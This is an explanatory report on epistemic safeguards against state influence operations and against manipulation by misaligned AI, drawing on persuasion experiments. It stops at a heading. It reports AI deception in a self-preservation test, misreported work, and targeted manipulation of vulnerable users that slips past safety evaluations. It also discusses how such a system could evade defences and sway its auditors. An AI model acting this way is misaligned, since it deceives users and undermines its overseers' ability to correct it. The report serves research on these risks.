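# Epistemic Safeguards Against Foreign Influence Operations and Against Manipulation by AI Systems

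## What are the two threats, and which safeguards are meant to meet them?

Epistemic safeguards are practices and institutions that protect people's ability to find out what is true. Democracies built many of their current safeguards to counter disinformation from foreign states. A newer worry is that an AI system might mislead or manipulate people in pursuit of an aim that no state, company or user gave it. The same defences may not work against both threats, even though the two can look identical to someone reading a slanted message.

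These safeguards protect epistemic security. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes that produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Because the definition concerns processes, a society can lose epistemic security without sophisticated lies. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) gives the example of the riots that followed an attack in Southport, England, in 2024. Official information came late, invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in its absence, and crowds attacked Muslim and migrant communities.

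### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. States ran them long before the internet. In the 1980s the Soviet KGB spread the story that the United States had created HIV as a weapon against Black people. The essay *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age* describes the methods, which included bribes to newspaper editors, sponsored conferences and articles from supposed scientific journals.

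European officials now use the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" for a pattern of manipulative, coordinated behaviour that need not be illegal. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents during 2025 (EEAS, 2026). It attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China. The remaining 65% had no proven author, though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

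Analysts describe such operations as a chain so that defenders can see where to break it. A simplified version has five links: a sponsor who plans and pays, content production, fake or laundered sources, distribution, and an audience. Laundering means passing a story through intermediate outlets until its origin is hidden.

The campaigns against Armenia before its parliamentary election of June 2026 show all five. Researchers call the operation behind them Storm-1516, a label for a recurring digital footprint rather than an organisation. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined forty-five of these campaigns.

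The sponsor of an influence operation is the hardest part to identify. Even in the well-studied case of Storm-1516, the answer to who ordered it is partly inferred. Microsoft regards Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg outfit whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 US election. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, found that people and organisations close to the Russian government were involved. The Washington Post named a suspected military intelligence officer as paymaster, but French investigators could not confirm that he took part directly.

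The content consisted of invented stories, many of which claimed that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan was handing over territory, that he would take in 250,000 refugees, or that his wife was seeing another man. Fake news sites served as the stories' apparent sources. One of them, armeniadaily.am, had belonged to a real Armenian company until 2019, and new operators registered the address in late 2025. DFRLab suggests that they wanted it because search engines rank established sites higher. DFRLab also suspects that the site's articles were automatically translated from Russian, because they were in fluent Armenian but had odd Russian words in the middle of sentences.

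The operation spread its content through a cluster of accounts on X, some of which had already been used in other countries' elections. At least seven belonged to a network of commercial marketing accounts that had moved from promotional posts to politics, and DFRLab assesses with moderate confidence that some accounts were paid. The audience was probably not Armenian, since 91% of the posts in a sample of fifteen campaigns were in English and only two campaigns contained any Armenian. Those fifteen campaigns drew over 149.5 million views, a figure that counts how often posts appeared in front of people and doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

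### Misaligned AI and two cases often confused with it

A misaligned AI is a system that acts on aims its developers and users did not intend. Here, a system has an aim if its behaviour consistently pushes towards some outcome, whether or not it is conscious or has desires.

A model can be misaligned because developers train its behaviour rather than write it line by line, and training can go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the model draws the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they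 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Three situations need separating, since all of them can end with an AI producing manipulative text.

A state may use an obedient AI, for example by having it write a thousand posts in Romanian. This is already common. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) counted 102 reported cases of people using generative AI to interfere with or influence elections in 2023 and 2024, spread over 41 elections, most of them with no identified culprit. The steps of an influence operation stay the same, but AI makes one or two of them cheaper. A state may also try to reach the public through somebody else's AI. EEAS suspects Portal Kombat, a Russian network of websites, of publishing large amounts of text so that chatbots trained on it will repeat Russian claims.

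An AI developer, or a small group inside the company, could steer its own chatbot by training or instructing it to secretly favour a product, party or policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the nearest equivalent under "tampering", which means interfering with a system's development to alter its later behaviour. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established how feasible this is in practice. Many companies are starting to place sponsored content in AI conversations, which is a milder and more visible form of steering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment broadly enough to cover behaviour that conflicts with users' intentions, but under the narrower definition used here, a chatbot that works against its user on its developer's instructions is not misaligned.

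In the remaining case, an AI pursues an aim that nobody gave it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objectives that someone gives a system at deployment from influence that arises from training. Its example of the second is sycophancy, which a model can learn when training on people's preferences rewards answers that agree with the user. The graver possibility is a system that shapes people's beliefs to evade their oversight. Unintended behaviour is well documented. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. But the claim that a misaligned system would run a persuasion campaign is a forecast, unlike the claim that Russia interferes in elections.

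In 2020, Seger and colleagues described "adversaries and blunderers" as the two sources of epistemic harm. A misaligned AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it would result from a blunder and then behave like an adversary.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's view by argument, information or appeal, whether honest or not. When a man told GPT-4 that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel of the World Trade Center, the model responded with what most people would call good persuasion. It replied that steel can fail without melting, because it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius.

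Deception means causing a false belief, either by making false statements or by leaving out important facts. In one laboratory exercise, researchers instructed Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. When asked where the new model had gone, Claude Opus 3 answered that it believed it was the new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces both conversations.

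Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. For example, a chatbot might tell an anxious user that an investment opportunity closes tonight and that everyone else has already invested. Both statements might be true, but the message still works by rushing the user into a decision before they can think it through.

Persuasion, manipulation and deception overlap, and authors define them differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) classes manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. It distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the process used. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and gives a person reasons to weigh, whereas manipulation bypasses that reasoning. On this account, manipulation does a kind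 of harm even when it fails, because the manipulator treats the person's judgement as an obstacle. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits subliminal and exploitative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers also disagree about how to recognise manipulation in a given case, which makes it harder to write rules or build filters against it.

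A campaign can also mislead using only true statements, usually by selecting which ones to report. An outlet that accurately reports every crime by members of one minority, and no crimes by anyone else, will leave its readers with a false picture. In 2014 the Russian state channel RT advertised on buses in Washington, D.C., with a drawing of former Secretary of State Colin Powell holding up a vial, a line saying that Iraq had had no weapons of mass destruction, and a figure for civilian deaths. *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age*, written by a former State Department intelligence official who found the advertisement convincing, lists truthful stories among the ordinary tools of an influence operation. More often, truth and falsehood are mixed. In 2019 rumours on WhatsApp that Britain's Metro Bank was in trouble led customers to withdraw their money. The bank was solvent, but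 its share price had fallen, and according to Seger this grain of truth made the rumour believable. Checking claims one at a time would catch the false part of the Metro Bank story but nothing in the RT advertisement.

### The four safeguards

Content provenance is verifiable information on who or what made a file and how the file has changed since. The main industry standard, C2PA, defines signed records called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a record to the picture and signs it with a secret key, so that software can check who signed and detect tampering with what they signed. This safeguard addresses the third link of the chain, the fake source, because a forger can copy a broadcaster's logo but cannot produce its signature. No single body runs the system, so camera makers, software firms, publishers and AI developers each have to adopt it, and platforms decide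 whether users see the record.

Platform integrity teams handle distribution. They are staff employed by online services to find and remove deceptive networks of accounts. Their main target is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. This approach appeals to companies that do not want to judge political disputes, largely because a team can act without deciding whether a post is true. TikTok, for instance, disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts around Moldova's 2025 election. In the EU, the Digital Services Act adds public supervision and the threat of large fines. Outside investigators such as DFRLab supply leads.

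Media literacy is aimed at the audience. It covers lessons in checking where a claim comes from and a newer method called inoculation, or prebunking, in which people see weakened examples of a manipulation technique so that they recognise it later. Schools, public authorities, charities and sometimes the platforms provide it. EEAS argues that sponsors have less reason to pay for manipulation if it stops delivering influence.

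Deliberative institutions are bodies that reach a judgement through informed, structured discussion. In a typical citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen by lot hear experts and advocates from several sides, then argue in small groups before voting on recommendations. Governments, parliaments and city councils commission these assemblies and usually hire an independent organisation to run them. Their purpose is to settle hard public questions, and protection against propaganda is at most a side benefit. They too work on the audience, but as a group, so someone convinced by a story while alone with a phone faces questions about it from others who have heard the opposing case. *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, a framework for diagnosing the health of democracies, lists deliberation among the things a democracy needs in order to work.

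None of the four safeguards targets the sponsor. That is the job of sanctions and the police, which need a person or an organisation to act against.

### What the defences assume about the attacker

Each safeguard assumes a certain kind of attacker, modelled mostly on states. Investigators can connect fake websites because, as DFRLab explains, building dozens of them by hand is expensive, so operators reuse hosting, templates and code. An AI that could build every site from scratch at little cost might leave far less to match. Provenance measures assume that the attacker needs to misrepresent what something is, so they don't hinder an AI that argues under its own name. Prebunking relies on tricks that stay recognisable from one use to the next, but Smith and colleagues note that a conversational agent can change its argument from turn to turn in response to what the user reveals. A citizens'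 assembly is only as independent as its briefing material, some of which its organisers or members might now prepare with an AI's help.

The safeguards' assumptions fit even less well when the manipulation comes from an AI assistant that people already consult. The assistant writes the content, acts as its source and delivers it to one person, in a private conversation that no integrity team monitors for fake accounts. The central question is which of these assumptions still hold when the attacker is an AI, and how much protection each safeguard still offers where they don't.

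## How much do influence operations and AI persuaders change people's minds?

The need for safeguards depends on how much attackers could achieve without them. Researchers have found little sign that Russia's best-known social media campaign changed opinions or votes. AI systems are far more persuasive in experiments, where a single conversation can shift people's opinions more than a campaign advertisement does. But most of that effect disappeared when researchers hid the persuasion in people's everyday chatbot use.

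The studies measure persuasion in different ways. In some, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and researchers report the average shift in points compared with a control group. Others report the change in the share of people who support a policy, so someone who moves from mild opposition to mild support counts as a full convert. Points from the two kinds of study are not interchangeable. Expressing shifts in standard deviations makes them easier to compare, because it divides each shift by how much people's answers normally vary.

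### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. The polling company YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account these users followed, 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as state-run.

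The campaign reached many people, but most of them saw few of its posts. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million American users had at least one Russian post in their feeds. Yet 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month before the vote, the average feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The Russian posts also went mainly to people who already agreed with them. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did.

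People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move further towards Donald Trump's positions on eight issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. They were also no more likely to switch to Trump, choose a third party or stay at home. The central estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote share by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. For comparison, he won Wisconsin, one of the closest states, by 0.77 points.

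Eady and colleagues also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out, because a study can fail to detect an effect that exists. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they could exclude anything above 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is nearly six times the effect of the stealth chatbot described below, so they could have missed an effect on attitudes as small as the chatbot's.

The study's design has other limits. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a user's feed but not which ones the user read. They studied only Twitter, so they did not cover the hacking allegedly used to expose damaging information about opponents. Because users chose whom to follow, the results show associations and cannot settle cause and effect.

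The survey could not measure distrust of the election itself either. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from Americans' belief that it had worked. Arguments over Russian interference cast doubt on the legitimacy of Trump's presidency, and the resulting mistrust may have made people more willing to believe claims of voter fraud in 2020. If so, a state can benefit from an operation that persuades nobody, as long as people in the target country talk about it enough.

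### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most of the Russian posts reached people as retweets by accounts they followed, whereas a chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults to find out what makes such conversations persuasive. Each participant rated a political statement, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular stance, then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

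A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 3.6 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model, which moved readers by 6.9 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than post-training, the stage after initial training in which developers shape how a model behaves. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

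Hackenburg and colleagues then tried post-training aimed purely at persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. On openly available models this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It made a small version of Meta's Llama about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without going through a company that might refuse to help. The same procedure added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, and training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made almost no difference.

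The models' instructions also made a difference. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology and campaigning did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and exchanging personal stories.

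Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The researchers gave the models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions nine more details such as age, gender and party. This is evidence against the popular fear that an AI will find the one argument each voter can't resist. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that can draw on months of a user's private conversations, which none of these models had.

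The most persuasive conditions all produced many checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. In those conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

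The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When a large Llama model was told to use made-up information, it made more false claims than it did under the ordinary fact-based instruction, but it didn't persuade people any better. Fact-checking might therefore remove false claims from an AI's arguments but leave much of their persuasive effect.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI chatbots with campaign advertisements, a standard way for campaigns to change minds, in two experiments with 19,145 people. In August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges, and others to talk with one of four AI models that argued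 for the same policy. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

On a second issue, the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the experiment's own advertisement blank. The researchers instead used a result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

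In November 2025 they tested newer models, which brought the total to seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8, though the margins of error overlap. The models almost never refused to argue for their assigned side, and a refusal occurred in only one conversation in the second experiment.

A chatbot that gets seven turns of someone's attention has an obvious advantage over a one-minute video. The survey setting also helped the advertisement, because paid participants sit through a video that they might skip at home. Research on real campaigns finds much smaller effects. Eady and colleagues cite work that puts the effect of targeted campaign advertising on vote choice at about 0.7 percentage points. Vote choice is harder to shift than an opinion on college fees, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about using any survey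 experiment to predict effects outside the survey.

Chen and colleagues also reused the fact-based instruction from the 2025 experiments and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Opinions shifted more in conversations that urged people to do something, such as call their representative, but not in those that cited sources and numbers. These are correlations, and a chatbot may urge action only when a user already seems to be starting to agree. Still, the results suggest that telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

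### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, addressed the role of information more directly while testing whether AI can out-persuade people who are good at persuasion. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026, without telling participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In the first three experiments, each person discussed one of ten UK policy positions, typically for 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

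The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of an online survey panel to world champion debaters. The researchers ran a tournament for 1,154 amateurs and invited the top tenth to take part. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to do research beforehand and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

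| Human persuaders | Number | Paid research and live practice | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours' research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours' research, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |
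| Professional canvassers | 19 | None, but a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters was calculated from its result in the same experiment, while its other leads were calculated from its average across three experiments. Within each experiment, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached and 4.1 points after.

During eight hours of coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's views. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. The researchers estimated an effect for each persuader, and none was above the AI's average.

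Hackenburg and colleagues did remove the AI's advantage when they held it to the debaters' speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. The AI had therefore won by fitting more argument into the same conversation, and showed no sign of greater skill sentence for sentence.

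This is stronger evidence that volume matters than the 2025 correlations are, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. But it doesn't separate the effect of facts from that of everything else in a longer, faster reply. It also doesn't overturn Chen and colleagues' finding, since a model can fail to follow an instruction to use facts, or follow it badly.

The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims contributed as much as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned something.

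The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity, or to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extended from survey answers to behavior, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from changing a vote.

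Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated their views again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

### Eight weeks with a stealth persuader

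In all these experiments, people agreed to a conversation and the persuader went straight to the subject. An assistant that hides its purpose has to wait until the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built such an assistant for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and gave it to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Like a commercial product, it could search the web, write code and generate images. Participants could import preferences that another chatbot had stored about them, and they used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment began.

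The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to every citizen. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The second group, the control, used the ordinary assistant. The third group did too, but then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

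Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412). Support for a proposal to pay adults $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point after the covert persuasion, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

The stealth assistant had few openings to discuss basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform for all groups, but 40% of the stealth group still never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it connects with jobs, money and automation, and because few people hold fixed views on it. Other issues would have offered fewer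 openings. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Stealth users averaged about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, so an assistant that used every opening would have had one chance to discuss immigration for every five users and one to discuss abortion for every forty.

Users whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings for persuasion received more than twice as many arguments as users with few, but they were no more persuaded. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

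Users in the stealth group were slightly more likely to report that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably risk more complaints.

In a smaller test during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave half of them a balanced view and the other half a favourable one. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is five times the main stealth effect. A slanted assistant seems to have much more influence when users ask it about the subject it is slanted on.

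The experiment probably overstates the effect of stealth persuasion in some ways, since it used a soft issue and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. In other ways it may understate what a determined developer could do. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained models to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content.

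### From one conversation to a population

These results fit together once the size of an effect is separated from the number of people who experience it:

**Total effect = reach × chance of a persuasive conversation × effect of that conversation**

Reach is the share of the population that uses the persuader's channel. The chance of a persuasive conversation is the share of those users who have at least one. The last term is the average effect on those who have one.

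In the field experiment, reach was 1 because everyone used the assistant. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who came across the subject because merely mentioning basic income did not count as arguing a side. Among people who heard the argument because of the instructions, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.136. The formula gives 1 × 0.51 × 0.068, or about 0.035. This matches the measured total of 0.034 because the researchers calculated 0.068 by dividing that total by the increase in the share who heard the argument. Their calculation assumes that the instructions affected opinions only by leading people to hear the argument.

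If each stealth user who heard the argument had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the total effect would have been 1 × 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 (0.16 to 0.21, given the uncertainty in the open conversation's effect). The measured total was about a fifth of that. Missed opportunities therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and it fell by about another factor of five because a passing remark persuades less than an open conversation. The common explanation that people rarely talk politics with chatbots accounts for the smaller part of the gap.

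Suppose that 40% of a country's adults use one assistant and that its developer secretly steers it for eight weeks. Opinion across the population would shift by 0.4 × 0.51 × 0.068, or about 0.014 standard deviations (interval zero to 0.028). The one-point shift in users' support for the $1,500 payment would become 0.4 points across the population (interval −0.6 to +1.5). A real campaign would probably gain less on most subjects, because the experimental assistant argued against whatever each user believed, while a campaign for one side can only win over people who don't already support it.

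An open persuader could match that 0.014 by talking once with each of 4% of adults, because 0.04 × 0.36 is about 0.014. The difficulty is getting them to talk. If opinions fade as they did in the 2026 follow-up, a conversation many months before an election will have lost about six-sevenths of its effect by polling day.

### The dispute over AI disinformation

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, is among those who think the danger to elections is overstated. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that political views are hard to shift, that attention is scarce, and that people discount messages from sources they distrust. He expects them to treat chatbots the same way. With Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study misinformation and how people evaluate claims, Simon has also argued that the minority who look for conspiratorial or anti-establishment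 content already have plenty of it, so making it cheaper to produce would add to the supply without enlarging the audience.

Other sceptics argue that competition limits persuasion. A new source has to win trust from people who already have sources they like, while rivals have a strong incentive to expose its mistakes. These sceptics add that governments and large media companies will have AI at least as good as a propagandist's, so any advantage should be short-lived. This last argument is weaker when the manipulator is a misaligned AI rather than a foreign state. If a government or newspaper relies on the manipulator as its own assistant, access to the best AI offers no protection.

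Since the experiments of 2026, sceptics have changed their argument but not abandoned it. In September, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) accepted that the latest systems are good at persuasion but argued that real-world influence may be much harder to achieve. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems. It argues that if they worked outside the laboratory as they do inside it, the results should be visible, and it finds no evidence of them.

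By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, in a post that Tadepalli reproduces. Linch (2026), a writer at the research organisation Forethought, doubts in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI systems' lead over professional persuaders extends beyond the laboratory, and stresses how hard it is to know how persuasive these systems are. But in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) expects AI systems to surpass the best human persuaders, probably soon, and considers this a key ability in many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a slower danger, in which persuasive AI might help aggressive ideologies keep their followers, who would then shield themselves and their children from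 everyone else's AI.

The sceptics better explain what has happened outside the laboratory so far, including the missing effect of the 2016 campaign, the small effects of real advertising and the poor results of the stealth assistant. The evidence is weaker for their claim that people are hard to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. People's minds are fairly easy to change in a real conversation, at least for a while. The sceptics' strongest argument is therefore that such conversations are rare.

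That scarcity could change. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026, and politics and social issues more broadly nearly 6%. These shares are small, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week.

People who expect large effects can explain the laboratory results, including the AI's victory over world-class debaters and the extra donations, but they have no example of similar effects at scale. The evidence also doesn't establish that AI will become far more persuasive than humans. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage disappeared when it wrote at human speed, which suggests that the advantage came from writing more. That advantage may be limited because people can only read so much. Better post-training could raise the limit, and nobody has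 yet tested the effect of repeated, openly persuasive conversations with a trusted assistant over many months.

Simon worries most that people may lose faith in elections if they come to believe that politicians use AI to rig them, even if this hardly ever happens. Eady and colleagues raised the same possibility about Russia. False alarms about AI persuasion could therefore reduce trust in elections.

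Almost all of this evidence concerns mass opinion, where the main limit is reach. But a misaligned AI might not need to persuade large numbers of people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that such a system could influence the judgement of the people assigned to audit it. The first two terms of the formula are close to 1 for these auditors, because talking to the system is their job, but none of these experiments measured the third term for them.

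## How would a misaligned AI's campaign differ from a state's?

There is no documented case of a misaligned AI running a mass persuasion campaign, but AI systems have shown some of the behaviour it would require. Models have manipulated simulated users and lied about their own work, and an AI agent has publicly attacked a man who rejected code it had submitted. A misaligned assistant would differ from a state mainly in that it would already be talking to the people it influenced, its developer would hold most of the evidence, and possibly nobody would know its aim.

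The table marks each entry as measured, inferred or speculative. A measured entry describes something observed in real use or in an experiment. An inferred entry follows from known facts, but no study has checked it directly. A speculative entry is one that no case yet supports.

| | A state | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Limited by money and staff, though AI makes both go further (measured) | Copies of one model can hold millions of conversations (measured); copies all pursuing one hidden aim (speculative) |
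| Targeting | Broad audiences, many of whom already agree (measured) | Susceptible users (measured, but only with simulated users); officials, engineers and journalists (speculative) |
| Motive | Known interests and recurring stories (measured) | Possibly unknown, and possibly concerned with its own oversight (inferred from tests) |
| Channel | Fake sites and accounts, friendly outlets (measured) | Its own conversations and the work people give it (inferred) |
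| Traces | Reused servers, templates and accounts in public view (measured) | Detailed logs that the developer holds (measured); few public traces (inferred) |
| Exposure to punishment | Sanctions, lost trade, prosecution of its agents (inferred) | Retraining or withdrawal, with unknown deterrent effect (speculative) |

### Scale and targeting

A state that wants to argue with a million people has to pay for it, whether it hires staff or rents AI models. A popular assistant already holds millions of conversations because people come to it. Its copies all run on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. If training has given one copy a slant, the others have it too, and they can all push users in the same direction without communicating. Paid human propagandists vary more and tend to make different mistakes.

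Shared weights help the defender as well. Someone who finds the slant in one copy has probably found it in all of them, and the developer can correct every copy with one update. But this relies on the model treating a tester like any other user, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training can produce a model that doesn't.

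The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama that had already been through safety training. Other language models played users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle. Although nobody told it to manipulate anyone, the model learned to report success when a flight booking failed, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, since those users rewarded encouragement.

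In a further test, the only simulated users who rewarded such answers were those whose background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Choosing whom to manipulate is a different skill from personalising arguments, which added little in the persuasion experiments.

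On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples to the training improved their test scores but did little to change their behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Real people may give fainter hints about themselves than these descriptions did, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to how often such targeting would arise in a commercial product.

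A misaligned AI could also focus on powerful people. A small number of engineers and officials make most decisions about training, testing and regulating an AI system, and journalists influence what both groups worry about. States have long courted such people, as the KGB did when it bribed newspaper editors. An AI would have easier access to them, because many of them use AI systems at work.

No study has measured how far an assistant could sway these people on a question that matters to it. The closest evidence comes from simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional workplaces in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions and coached humans to disclose confidential information.

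### Motive

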